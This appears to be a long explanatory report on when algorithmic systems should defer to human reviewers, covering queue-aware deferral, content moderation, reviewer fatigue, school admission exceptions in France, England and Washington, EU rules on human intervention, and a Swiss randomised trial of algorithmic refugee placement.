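| Queries already waiting | Price of a review | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

A fixed threshold of 60 percent would be too low when no queries are waiting and too high when four are. Earlier in the session, the penalty for deferring a query must also account for delays to queries that haven't arrived yet, and it is never less than 0.31.

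Accounting for the queue makes no difference if the experts always finish before the next query arrives. When they were slower in the experiments, rules that ignored the queue generally did much worse. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) applies queue control to services where a chatbot takes each task first and a human agent takes over if necessary.

Load can also rise because the model gets worse. If fraudsters change tactics, the model may make more errors at the same confidence score, so more cases deserve a review just when reviewers are busiest. Wang and Rachev prove that the system should then send reviewers cases it would normally handle itself, using the queue as a buffer until someone fixes the model. But if enough cases arrive and the model is unreliable enough, no threshold can maintain safety standards without the queue growing forever, and the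 service needs more reviewers or a better model.

### Deciding, admitting and scheduling together

A platform with a queue also has to decide what happens to a case while it waits and which case a reviewer sees next. Lykouris and Weng treat these decisions together in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024, since revised). They cite 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month on Facebook and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer.

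In their model, the platform first classifies a new post, provisionally leaving it up or removing it. It then decides whether to admit the post to the review queue. Finally, it schedules the queue by choosing which post to review next. Reviewers in the model are always right and reverse the platform's mistakes.

A harmful post does damage in every period it stays up, and wrongly removing a harmless one also causes a loss in every period. An early review therefore saves more than a late one, and a review after the end of the post's lifetime saves nothing. Let $r_k$ be the expected loss per period for posts of type $k$ when the platform makes the better of the two automatic decisions. Let $\ell_k$ be the lifetime of such a post and $Q_k$ the number already waiting. The platform admits a post if

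$$\beta\,r_k\,\ell_k\ \ge\ Q_k.$$

The left-hand side is the loss a review could prevent, times a constant $\beta$ that converts it into a queue length. Lykouris and Weng set $\beta$ to $1/\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$, where $K$ is the number of types and $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest lifetime. With two types that both last 200 periods, $\beta$ is 0.05. If each post of a type loses 0.5 per period without review, the platform admits another post of that type when at most five are waiting. If each loses 0.1, the limit is one. Reviewers then take the oldest post from the type whose queue is largest when weighted by how quickly they can review that type.

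This rule and a threshold on average harm can select different posts for review. Suppose each post of one type is equally likely to do 0.1 units of harm or 0.1 units of good per period. These posts are exactly borderline, but leaving them up loses only 0.05 on average compared with a perfect decision. Each post of a second type does 1 unit of harm with probability 0.3 and 1 unit of good otherwise. Without review, the platform should clearly leave these posts up, yet doing so loses 0.3 on average. A threshold that selects borderline posts would send reviewers the first type, although reviewing the second type prevents six times as much loss.

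Lykouris and Weng also compare extreme policies in a case where one post arrives per period and a review takes two periods on average. The reviewers can review only half the posts, so even the best policy in their benchmark loses half of what a platform without reviewers would lose. Sending every post to the reviewers loses at least two thirds of that amount, because the queue grows until many posts expire before anyone sees them. The average loss above the benchmark can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime under either extreme policy, but grows at most with its square root under the admission rule.

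### Learning from delayed reviews

So far we have assumed that the platform knows how harmful each type of post is. In practice it has to learn this from reviews, but it gets reviews only for the posts it admits, and they arrive late because the posts wait in the queue. Admitting more posts produces more information but also delays it.

A standard solution is optimism, which here means assuming that reviewing an unfamiliar type will prevent as much loss as the evidence allows. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail. In their example, half of text posts are harmful, and reviewers already have a long queue of them when videos start to appear. Ninety-five percent of the videos are harmful, but the platform doesn't know this. The text queue always stays longer than the video queue, so reviewers almost certainly never get to a video. With no data on videos, the platform leaves them all up.

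The optimistic rule doesn't account for how reviewing one video would help the platform classify many later ones. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a separate place in the queue for a post of a type the platform is too unsure how to classify. Reviewers handle that post first, but the place holds only one post at a time, so reviews done for learning can't take up all their time.

A question-answering model can get stuck in a similar way. If a few early reviews happen to make it look accurate on some kind of question, the system stops deferring those questions, so no later reviews correct the error. The algorithm in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate. It defers more at first, but still compares the expected error with the current price of a review.

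The experiments used mathematics problems and medical exam questions, with correct answers in place of expert judgments. The model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. On the medical questions, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two models was right only 79 percent of the time. A rule that assumed the confidence scores were accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on these questions as the best learning rule. On the mathematics problems, where confidence was more informative, the same assumption worked about as well as the main learning algorithm. A confidence threshold can therefore be wrong even when the load never changes.

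### Learning who is good at what

These queueing models treat reviewers as interchangeable. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* instead learns what each person or model is good at while cases arrive. Each agent has a target share of the cases, such as 10 percent for a human expert and 90 percent for a model. If $\mu_a(x)$ is the chance that agent $a$ gets a case with features $x$ right, the best policy gives the case to the agent with the highest value of

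$$\mu_a(x)-\lambda_a,$$

where $\lambda_a$ is the shadow price of the agent's capacity. For the two analysts, a price of 0.20 on analyst 1's time and zero on analyst 2's is enough to reach 1.80. Case A goes to analyst 2, because 0.90 is more than 0.95 − 0.20, and case B goes to analyst 1, because 0.90 − 0.20 is more than 0.60. The system can then handle A before B arrives, provided it has a good estimate of the price.

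The algorithm estimates the price with a virtual queue, a running count of how far an agent is above its target share $\alpha_a$. After each case, the count becomes

$$Q_a \leftarrow \max\{0,\ Q_a+I_a-\alpha_a\},$$

where $I_a$ is 1 if the agent received the case and 0 if not. The algorithm then uses $\eta Q_a$ in place of $\lambda_a$, with $\eta$ set to 0.5 in the experiments. Suppose an analyst has a target of 25 percent and a count of zero. Receiving a case raises the count to 0.75, which lowers the analyst's score for the next case by 0.375. If the next three cases go elsewhere, the count returns to zero.

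Across tabular, text and image datasets, this method did better than random assignment with the same workload shares. On medical images, two classifiers trained at different hospitals had an error rate of about 23 percent when they split the work equally. An optimistic benchmark that had learned from the test cases and had no workload limits had an error rate of 16 percent. Most of the agents were models, but one dataset used human classifications of noisy photographs.

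Every agent with a target share kept receiving cases, so the algorithm kept learning what each one was good at without deliberate experimentation. Assigning cases in batches of 100 improved results a little more, but cases had to wait. Very large batches did worse because the system learned too slowly.

However, the method sets each analyst's share of the cases rather than their hours, so an analyst with a 25 percent share gets twice as much work if the number of cases doubles. A service with large swings in demand would have to change the shares or use daily limits like those of Alves and colleagues. The method also assumes immediate feedback on whether each decision was right, which is rarely available in fraud detection or refugee placement.

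Some organisations have a fixed number of consultations instead of a team on duty. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* mentions 2024 work by Reid and colleagues on deferral with a total budget of this kind. The caseworker's rule for saving overrides applies here too, but with the gain from consulting an expert replacing the gain from an override. An unused consultation can be used later, so it can make sense to refuse one even when the expert is available. With a team on duty, there is less reason to hold back when the queue is empty, because an analyst's idle hour can't be saved.

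### Tired reviewers

Reviewers may also become less accurate as they work. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) describe a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, more than three times the usual number. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases the reviewer has handled and uses this count when deciding whether to defer the next one.

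They simulate a person who improves during a short warm-up and then tires. After the warm-up, accuracy following $\rho$ cases is

$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-m)}},$$

where $m$ is the point of steepest decline and $k$ determines how steep it is. Suppose accuracy falls from a peak of 100 percent towards 70 percent, with $k=0.1$ and $m=37.5$. It is then about 98 percent after 10 cases, 85 percent after 38 and 73 percent after 60.

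Giving a person an extra case therefore lowers their accuracy on later cases, an effect the single-case rule leaves out. Suppose this person has handled 10 cases and will receive 50 more. Adding one case now moves each of those 50 one place further along the curve. These small losses add up to the whole drop from 98 to 73 percent, or 0.25 correct decisions. If the model would get the extra case right 90 percent of the time, giving it to the person gains 0.08 correct decisions on that case and loses 0.25 on the later ones.

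FALCON learns by trial and error in simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images. The person's share of the work has upper and lower limits, and a penalty increases during training whenever the share is outside them. For example, limits of 55 and 65 percent leave roughly 40 percent of the images to the model.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume human accuracy is constant. The table gives results for everyday photographs, using fatigue patterns that none of the systems had been specifically trained on. Each number is the accuracy averaged over different ways of dividing the work between person and model.

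| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Rapid fatigue | 71.7 | 67.5 |

The advantage was larger when the reviewer got tired. Sharing the work also beat both the person alone and the model alone when the person tired at a normal or rapid rate, but not when the person stayed accurate. CoMatch similarly did worse when participants received too many patients, though they were short of time rather than tired.

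All the reviewers were simulated. For one test, the researchers took the decline in accuracy from a 1997 study of radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correct recall decisions fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings. They applied this decline to simulated reviews of colon tissue images, and FALCON again did best.

The simulation also makes every image equally tiring and difficult for the person, and it allows no recovery within a session. Real work differs in all these respects. A short break might improve accuracy more than giving extra cases to the model, but the simulation can't test this. The results show that a system can adapt to fatigue if fatigue follows the simulated curves, so a hospital would need to measure how its own reviewers tire before relying on the results.

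### When places are scarce too

Most of these methods assume that decisions don't compete for places. In refugee placement, though, a case can lose its best place to another case while it waits for a reviewer.

At the clinic, asking about patient B loses all its value as soon as the system confirms A in slot 1, but in the moderation model, a post loses value gradually as its review is delayed. When a system matches people to places, its review queue would need to prioritize cases whose places are about to be filled, or hold those places open, which would somewhat disadvantage other people.

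Dividing cases between reviewers also becomes harder. Alves and colleagues' program adds up each analyst's chance of being right, but two placement officers can both be right about their families and still want the same opening. Giving both families to one officer might be better, even if another officer would judge one of them slightly more accurately.

Bansak and colleagues' refugee algorithm accounts for the use of limited places and for local offices' backlogs, but not for the time an officer spends reviewing a placement before it is made.

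## How does individual review work in school and university admissions?

Most school admissions systems assign places using each applicant's ranking of schools and each school's priority order, which may depend on siblings at the school, distance, grades or a lottery number. They don't maximise a total such as expected jobs or transplants, which refugee and kidney programmes use to judge a matching. A reviewer who wants to make an exception therefore has to decide whose claim to the place is stronger.

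### Deferred acceptance and stability

Most school systems that assign places centrally use an algorithm called deferred acceptance, according to Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*. It works in rounds:

1. Every student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected student applies to the next school on their list. The school compares the new applicants with those it is already holding and again keeps the highest. It may reject someone it kept in an earlier round.
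3. When no rejected student has a school left to try, the provisional places become final.

Boston used to make school places final in every round. A family that ranked a popular school first and didn't get in could then find its second choice already filled by students who had ranked it first. Leaving out the favourite was often safer. Che and colleagues recount that when Chen and Sönmez tested this system in a laboratory, about 80 percent of participants misreported their preferences. Under deferred acceptance, ranking a popular school first doesn't weaken a student's claim to their second choice, so nobody can gain by misreporting.

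The result is also stable. No student is assigned a school they like less than having no place, and no student prefers a school with an empty seat to their own. There is no justified envy, which means that if a student would rather be at another school, everyone admitted there has higher priority than they do. Several stable matchings may exist, and deferred acceptance finds the one that is best for every student.

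Stability can rule out changes that would please everyone directly involved. Che and colleagues give an example in which two of three students would like to swap schools. The swap would not move the third student, but that student would also like one of the swapped seats and has higher priority for it than the student who would receive it. If an official approved the swap, the third student would have a legitimate complaint.

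### One exception and its consequences

Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one seat each, and four students apply.

| Student | Ranking of schools |
|---|---|
| $a$ | X, Y |
| $b$ | Y, Z |
| $c$ | Z, Y |
| $d$ | X |

At X, $a$ has priority over $d$. At Y, the priority order is $a$, $b$, $c$. At Z, $b$ has priority over $c$. Deferred acceptance assigns $a$ to X, $b$ to Y and $c$ to Z, and leaves $d$ without a place.

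An official then learns that $d$ has a medical condition that only X can support, and gives $d$ the seat. The outcome for the others depends on what the official does next.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original matching | X | Y | Z | none |
| $d$ gets X, no rerun | none | Y | Z | X |
| $d$ gets X, match rerun | Y | Z | none | X |
| X adds a seat for $d$ | X | Y | Z | X |

If the official reruns the match, $a$ applies to Y and displaces $b$, who applies to Z and displaces $c$. Student $c$ then applies to Y, where $a$ has higher priority, and ends up without a place. The official has probably compared $d$ with $a$, but $c$, who never applied to X, is the one who loses a place.

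Without a rerun, $a$ has no place but has a justified claim to Y, because $a$ has priority over $b$ there. If $a$ complains and wins, $b$ then has a justified claim to Z. Settling the complaints one at a time therefore leads to the same result as the rerun, but more slowly.

The rerun still leaves one complaint, because student $a$ still prefers X and X's published priorities still rank $a$ above $d$. The new matching is stable only if the official's decision counts as a change to those priorities, so the official needs a reason to rank $d$ above $a$.

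A chain of displacement ends when it reaches an empty seat or a student who can't displace anyone. If Z had a spare seat, $b$ would take it and $c$ would stay. Students $a$ and $b$ would each get their second choice instead of their first, and everyone would have a school.

Exceptions can also weaken families' incentive to list their preferences honestly. Student $d$ listed only X. If officials are more sympathetic to students who have no place at all, a family may do better by listing one school and then appealing than by listing three.

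### France: committees rank applicants first

France once left admission to non-selective university courses entirely to software. The platform, Admission Post-Bac (APB), let each applicant list up to 24 courses. *Décision n° MED-2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017), from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes its two algorithms. The first ranked applicants by their home education district, the order of their choices and their family situation, and broke ties by lottery. The second made offers in three phases, with at most one offer per applicant in each phase. The universities had no control over the final ranking.

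CNIL inspected the system after a complaint. It found that no human took part in these decisions, and that an applicant whom the algorithm had ranked too low had no other way into the course. When applicants contested a result, the ministry only explained that the course had too few places and repeated the legal criteria, and nobody re-examined the decision in light of what they had written. CNIL gave the ministry three months to stop making such decisions by automated processing alone and to provide human intervention that could take applicants' observations into account. It didn't address what should happen to other applicants when one applicant's challenge succeeds.

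On the day the decision became public, AFP's *Etudes supérieures* (2017) reported that the government would replace APB. Its successor, Parcoursup, has handled admissions since 2018, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020). Committees for each course now rank the applicants, and the platform then offers places in that order. When someone declines, the place goes to the next applicant.

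In the example, X's committee could read about $d$'s medical condition and rank $d$ above $a$ from the start. Student $c$ would still end up without a place, because reviewing cases early doesn't create more seats. But nobody would have to give up a seat they had already received, and $a$ would have no justified claim to X under the published order.

It also takes a lot of reviewing. In 2025 applicants received 4.2 million offers, an average of 4.9 for each person who received any, according to Parcoursup's *Bilan de la procédure d’admission 2025* (2025). Since nobody can attend more than one course, about four in five of those offers went unused. Committees have to assess many people who will end up elsewhere, as hospitals do when they screen kidney donors in advance.

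Admissions committees may rely on software for the ranking too. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government argued that, following CNIL's decision on APB, it had designed the 2018 law to require human intervention. The law committee had feared that the law would allow local algorithms to make decisions with no human involved. The government replied that this view was not based on any knowledge of how admissions committees really deliberate.

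Parcoursup also offers individual help after most offers have gone out. From 1 July, applicants without an offer can turn to a regional commission, according to Parcoursup's *Lettre d'information n°8 du 26 juin 2026* (2026). Parcoursup's *Tableau de bord* (2026) shows that 576,749 of the 660,399 applicants still at school had received at least one offer when the main phase ended on 11 July 2026. Another 26,626 had left the platform before receiving one, which leaves about 57,000 without an offer. By then, 5,781 had asked a commission for help.

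Commissions supported 22,235 applicants in 2025, and only 38 school-leavers still had no solution at the end of September, according to Parcoursup (2026). These commissions probably mostly offer places that are left over, so they rarely displace anyone. The figures don't show how many applicants got a course they had wanted.

### England: appeal panels can add seats

Parents in England can appeal to an independent panel when a school refuses their child a place. The *School Admission Appeals Code* (2022) has the force of law, and a panel's decision to admit a child is binding. The panel can give $d$ a seat at X without taking $a$'s, as in the last row of the table above.

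The appeal has two stages. In the first, the panel checks whether the admission rules were lawful and whether the school applied them correctly and impartially. It also decides whether admitting more children would harm the school's education or use of resources, which the Code calls prejudice. The child gets in if there would be no prejudice, and normally also if a mistake cost them a place.

Otherwise, the panel weighs the prejudice to the school against the child's reasons for wanting to go there, including what it offers that other schools can't. The school has to show how another child would actually affect, for instance, class sizes, the availability of teachers and the children already there. Having reached its published admission number isn't enough. The panel's estimate of this harm resembles the one that Annie Moore, the refugee placement software, shows an officer, but the panel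 has to make it without a formula.

When several families appeal for places at the same school, one panel should hear all the appeals if possible, and it must not decide any of them until it has heard them all. The panel first weighs each child's case only against the harm to the school. If more children have a strong enough case than the school can admit, the panel then compares their cases and chooses the strongest.

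Suppose a school could cope with two extra children, and four of seven appeals each outweigh the harm of admitting one more child. A panel that decided each appeal separately would admit all four children, but under the Code it admits only two. If two panels shared the appeals, each would have to decide independently and they might admit four between them, which is a good reason to use a single panel.

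An admissions mistake can also create more valid claims than seats. If a school measured distances wrongly and turned away ten children who should have got in, admitting all ten might seriously harm the school. The panel must then go on to the second stage, even though all ten families were right about the mistake.

The rules are stricter for infant classes, which the law limits to 30 pupils per teacher. If admitting another child would break the limit, the panel can generally uphold an appeal only if the child lost a place because of a mistake or if no reasonable authority would have refused admission. Child Law Advice lists children who win an appeal among the exceptions to the limit, so the school adds them to the class instead of removing another pupil.

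Extra seats protect $a$, $b$ and $c$, but they don't prevent every justified complaint. Suppose student $e$ also wanted X and had higher priority than $d$, but didn't appeal. The panel must ignore the waiting list, so it can admit $d$ ahead of $e$. Families who know how to appeal and can prepare a good case have an advantage.

England also has a form of early review. Before allocating any places, some grammar schools, which select by ability, reconsider children who failed the entrance test. A child who succeeds at this review then competes for a place on the same terms as everyone else. If the review finds that a child didn't meet the standard and the family appeals against that finding, the appeal panel checks only whether the review was fair, consistent and objective.

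### Washington: placements outside the lottery

In Washington, DC, families apply for places outside their local school through a common lottery called My School DC. The chancellor, who heads the school system, could also place a student directly if this served both the student's best interests and the overall interests of the school system.

The D.C. inspector general found that former schools chancellor Kaya Henderson gave certain officials and members of the public preferential treatment between April and August 2015, according to the office's *Fiscal Year 2017 Report on Activities*. Seven of the ten people who asked for special placements received preferential treatment, while the lottery left thousands of families on waiting lists, according to a Washington Post account quoted in *School choice in District of Columbia* (2017). Henderson replied that discretionary placements were very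 few and were for extraordinary circumstances, DCist reported.

The mayor suspended discretionary placements for 30 days in May 2017, and the next chancellor, Antwan Wilson, issued new rules in June. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Significant Activity Report* (2018) reproduces much of their text. A committee of at least three people reviews each request and makes a recommendation to the chancellor. It considers the student's needs and any alternatives, but also the space in the classroom, the length of the receiving school's waiting list, and whether the transfer would free a seat at another school in high demand. Current and former public officials can't apply.

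These questions deal with displacement better than the old rule did. They lead the committee to consider both the people waiting at X and the seat that a student leaves behind by moving. The committee doesn't have to trace who would have moved if the seat had gone to the next person on the waiting list.

The new rules also applied only to requests that entered the process. In autumn 2017, Wilson's child transferred to Wilson High School from another high school without going through the lottery or the committee. At the end of March, Wilson High School's waiting lists had held between 57 and 347 students in each grade. The official who arranged the transfer told investigators that she knew the school was in high demand but hadn't considered the waiting list, because she didn't normally deal with transfers. She agreed that the child had "absolutely" received preferential treatment.

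WTOP's *Probe details the events that led to ouster* (2018) reports that the inspector general found no evidence that the officials had intended to bypass the rules. The family could have asked the placement office for a voluntary transfer, and investigators concluded that it would have qualified. That process would also have determined whether Wilson High School was the right destination. The case shows how someone focused on solving one family's problem can overlook the other people who want the same seat, without meaning to harm them.

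### Seats that come free

An official who can't add a seat may be able to wait for one to open. *Dynamic Matching in School Choice* (Feigenbaum, Kanoria and colleagues, 2020) reports that over 80,000 students in New York received a high school place each March and about 10 percent didn't turn up in September, many because they had gone to private or charter schools. If $a$ moves away over the summer, $d$ can take X and nobody else's place has to change.

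Usually, though, someone at another school wants the empty seat, and filling it creates another vacancy. Suppose six students all rank six schools in the same order, and the student at the best school leaves. If the waiting list follows the original lottery order, each of the five remaining students moves up one school. If it reverses the lottery order, the student at the sixth school goes straight to the first, and nobody else moves.

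Feigenbaum and colleagues build this idea into a second round of deferred acceptance. Every student is guaranteed the seat they got in the first round, so nobody ends up worse off. Schools apply their usual priorities, such as for siblings or neighbours, and use the reversed lottery only to break ties. In a model with very many students, they prove that reversing the lottery minimises the number of moves without changing the overall distribution of places, provided the schools' order of popularity is the same in both rounds.

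They tested it on New York's applications for 2004–05. Of 81,884 students, 74,366 remained in the public system for the second round.

| | Students who change school | Without a place | At their first choice | At one of their top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | – | 9.3% | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Original lottery | 7,797 | 5.9% | 55.4% | 78.0% |
| Reversed lottery | 3,391 | 5.8% | 54.5% | 77.8% |

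The reversed lottery gave students nearly the same quality of places with fewer than half the moves. It gave slightly fewer students their first choice but also left slightly fewer without a school. Reducing moves is especially valuable after term has started, because each move then disrupts two classes.

Running the second round centrally also avoids long delays. Many cities use waiting lists, where a school makes offers, waits for answers and then makes more. In the simulation, waiting lists with the original lottery needed about 17 stages and 8,590 moves. If families took a week to answer each offer and give up their old seats, this would last at least four months. Reversing the lottery raised the number of stages to about 33, because schools kept making their first offers to the same few students with poor lottery numbers, who could accept only one each.

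These results come from simulations that assumed every student either left or kept the same preferences, but about 5 percent of New York students reapplied with a ranking that contradicted their first one. When preferences change a lot, the choice of lottery may affect the quality of places as well as the number of moves. France also redistributes places after withdrawals, and SIES (2025), the higher education ministry's statistics service, includes this phase in its admissions figures.

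A second round can help unlucky students without anyone reviewing their cases. But if an official reserves a vacated seat for $d$, whoever would otherwise have received it still loses out. That person is easier to overlook because they haven't had the seat yet.

### The right to human intervention

European law has two provisions that might help $d$. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by law. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Public admissions would usually come under the third, which requires the authorising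 law to provide suitable safeguards.

CNIL's decision on APB applied an older French law with a rule similar to Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate bill from this year's amendments to the AI Act, so its exact wording may have changed.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the person overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse their output, or decide not to use them in a particular case. High-risk systems include those that decide admissions or assign people to schools. The overseer's power doesn't by itself give $d$ a right to a new result.

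Schools and universities don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses of this type (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists education among the fields concerned. Some systems already on the market also have a grace period.

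Article 14 may not cover deferred acceptance. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that applies published priorities probably isn't an AI system in this sense, whereas a model trained to score applications would be. But Article 22 applies to automated processing of any kind.

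Neither provision specifies what happens to $a$, $b$ and $c$ when a review favours $d$. Human intervention could mean just correcting a fact. Suppose X recorded the wrong address for $d$, and the correct address gives $d$ priority over $a$. If the school finds the mistake before making offers, it can correct the address and rerun the match. If $a$ already has the seat, creating an extra place for $d$ is fairer than rerunning the match, because $a$ did nothing wrong.

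Review could also mean weighing something that the rules leave out, such as $d$'s medical condition. This is harder because a sympathetic reviewer may still have no seat to give, so applicants can't all have a right to succeed, even if they all have a right to a review. In its decision, CNIL criticised the ministry for replying with only the rules, which suggests that a reviewer must at least consider what the applicant has written.

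The other students have the same rights as $d$. If the system automatically reruns the match, it makes a new decision about each of them. Student $a$ could ask for a human review of losing X, $b$ of losing Y and $c$ of losing Z. One successful review could therefore lead to three more over the same three seats.

An override button that changed only $d$'s placement would be a poor way to comply with Article 14, because it would put $d$ at X and leave $a$ without a place. A better design would rerun the match with the change before any offers went out and show the official which applicants would move. The official could then see that $c$ would lose a place and check whether Z had room for one more.

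France holds the review earlier, before software makes the offers. If a committee really ranks the applicants at that stage, the decision isn't based solely on automated processing, and applicants may have no right under Article 22 to a second review. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. The decision might therefore still count as automated if the committee merely approved the ranking from its local software.

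### Reviewing the rules

An exception can harm people who took no part in it, so it may be better to review the rules than single results. If students with $d$'s condition should have priority at X, the authority could write this into the rules, which would also help students who would never have thought to appeal. Officials could also run the match under the old and new rules and compare who gets a place before announcing the results.

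Many of the problems with APB concerned its rules. A rapporteur quoted by the Sénat (2022), the upper house of the French parliament, objected that APB's criteria for ranking university applicants had a weak legal basis, had never appeared in any regulation and weren't public. Correcting a few results would have left those criteria in place. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale called for citizens to inspect public algorithms alongside CNIL's inspectors.

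Checking rules before the first offers go out can also prevent many individual corrections. In 2019, about 400 programmes on Parcoursup had incorrect settings, which affected applicants at the start of the admission phase, according to a document from the Assemblée nationale. The ministry then had to work out what each person's situation should have been and restore it.

A good rule can still give a bad result if someone enters the wrong address. An official who can only improve next year's rules can't help $d$ this year. Some circumstances are also too unusual for anyone to have written a rule about them, and a rule broad enough to cover them might admit many students with weaker reasons.

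Individual cases can also reveal faults in the rules. Appeal panels in England must report any unlawful admission arrangements they find to the school's admission authority and the local authority, so one family's appeal can lead to a change for everyone. If panels keep accepting the same argument, it probably belongs in the admission priorities, as with the common exceptions for liver patients.

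An authority can hold back some seats for later exceptions, but this also affects other students. If X held back its only seat, deferred acceptance would give Y to $a$ and Z to $b$, and $c$ would have no place. If no appeal succeeded, X could release the seat in a second round. Student $a$ would then move to X and $b$ to Y, and $c$ would get Z, so three students' placements would change even though no exception was made. A large school could reserve about as many seats as it had needed for successful reviews in past years, and release any unused ones before term begins.

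## Does human final say over algorithmic placement work in practice?

Agencies that use placement software usually leave the final decision to an official, but few experiments show what this achieves, partly because placements are hard to test. In an ordinary trial, researchers treat a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare them with the other half, the control group. This works for most drugs because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's health. It can fail when places are limited, because a treated person can take a place that someone in the control group would otherwise have had.

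### How shared places distort a trial

Suppose an agency has to place 20 refugees. It has ten openings in a strong town, where 60 percent of refugees find work, and ten in a weak town, where 40 percent do. Within each town, every refugee has the same chance of finding work, so the average employment rate is 50 percent however the agency places them.

The agency now tests software that sends people to the strong town whenever it has room. If the ten treated refugees go first, they fill all the openings there, and the control group goes to the weak town. In the trial, employment is 60 percent with the software and 40 percent without it. If the agency then used the software for everyone, employment would still be 50 percent.

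Shared places can also hide a real benefit. Suppose the software assigns the Syrian family, and the usual procedure assigns the family that competed with it for the town's last opening. The software sends the Syrian family to the city. That family loses five percentage points, but the other family can now take the opening in the town and gains 30. The trial would record a small loss for the treated family and a large gain for the control family, although the software caused both.

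Using the software only in alternate weeks doesn't solve the problem if places have to last all year, because the placements in one week determine which places are open in the next. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) lists studies of biased experiments on room-sharing, advertising and ride-sharing platforms, where customers often compete for the same rooms or drivers.

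A better solution is to give each group its own places. In the first example, each group would get five openings in each town. Both groups would then average 50 percent, and the trial would correctly find no effect.

### The Swiss trial

The Swiss trial of GeoMatch, which Bansak and colleagues believe was the first randomised trial of algorithmic refugee matching, reserved separate places for each of its two groups. Switzerland distributes asylum cases among its 26 cantons roughly in proportion to their populations, so about 179 of every 1,000 cases go to Zurich and two to Appenzell Innerrhoden. The State Secretariat for Migration also balances several nationalities across the cantons. For the trial, it split these quotas into two identical sets, one for each group.

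Whenever a placement officer entered an eligible case (a single person or a family), a computer assigned it to the treatment or control group with equal probability. In the treatment group, GeoMatch recommended a canton. In the control group, the computer drew a canton at random from those with room in the control quota. This was close to the usual Swiss procedure, in which officials follow the quotas without meeting the applicants or predicting their employment.

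The officers saw the same screen in both groups except for the recommended canton, and neither they nor the refugees knew where the recommendation came from. They could therefore react to the canton itself, but not to the fact that an algorithm had chosen it.

For each canton, GeoMatch predicted what share of the next three years each adult in a case would spend employed, then averaged the predictions for those adults. To save places for later arrivals, it simulated likely future cases, as Annie does at HIAS, and recommended the canton where placing the current case would interfere least with the places later cases were likely to need.

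The two groups had almost exactly the same mix of cantons, overall and within each group of nationalities. Any gain for the treated refugees therefore had to come from a better choice of who went where, rather than from getting more of the places in strong labour markets, as in the example of the two towns.

Separate quotas don't stop refugees in the two groups from competing for the same jobs, as job seekers did in the experiment by Altmann and colleagues. Such competition probably had little effect in this trial, because it placed only about 600 cases a year across the country.

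### Employment after three years

The main analysis covers the first 2,000 cases with three years of complete records, 1,001 in the treatment group and 999 in the control group. The Secretariat placed them between January 2020 and June 2023. More than half of the adults came from Afghanistan, and their average age was 28.

The researchers registered their analysis plan in March 2023, three years after the trial began but before they received any employment data. The plan named one primary outcome, the share of months over three years that the adults in a case worked. The table separates the planned results from those they added later. Effects are in percentage points.

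| Outcome | Control group | Effect | 95% interval | Planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months in work over three years | 22.3% | +2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 | Yes, primary |
| Any adult worked at some point | 60.9% | +2.3 | −1.61 to 6.13 | Yes, secondary |
| Months in work, 2022–2023 cases | 22.3% | +3.9 | 1.11 to 6.68 | No |
| Any adult in work at 36 months | 47.7% | +5.2 | 1.10 to 9.25 | No |
| Any adult held one job for six months | 40.2% | +5.6 | 1.50 to 9.64 | No |

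The primary result is a relative increase of about 10 percent, or 0.8 extra months of work over three years, with an interval that barely excludes zero. When the researchers counted each adult separately instead of averaging within cases, the estimate was 1.95 points, with an interval from −0.10 to 4.01. Other statistical methods gave nearly the same estimates, but the true effect could still be very small.

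The additional results suggest larger benefits. The two groups had similar employment for the first year, then the gap widened. Treated cases were also more likely to include someone who had kept a job for at least six months, but the effect on having any job was uncertain. Better placement may therefore help refugees stay in work more than it helps them find a first job.

The COVID-19 pandemic plausibly explains why the effect was larger in 2022 and 2023. GeoMatch was trained on employment data from before the pandemic, and refugees placed in 2020 spent nearly all of their first year under pandemic disruption. Among the cantons GeoMatch ranked in the upper half for a person, a higher rank predicted better employment in the later cohorts but not in the 2020 and 2021 cohorts.

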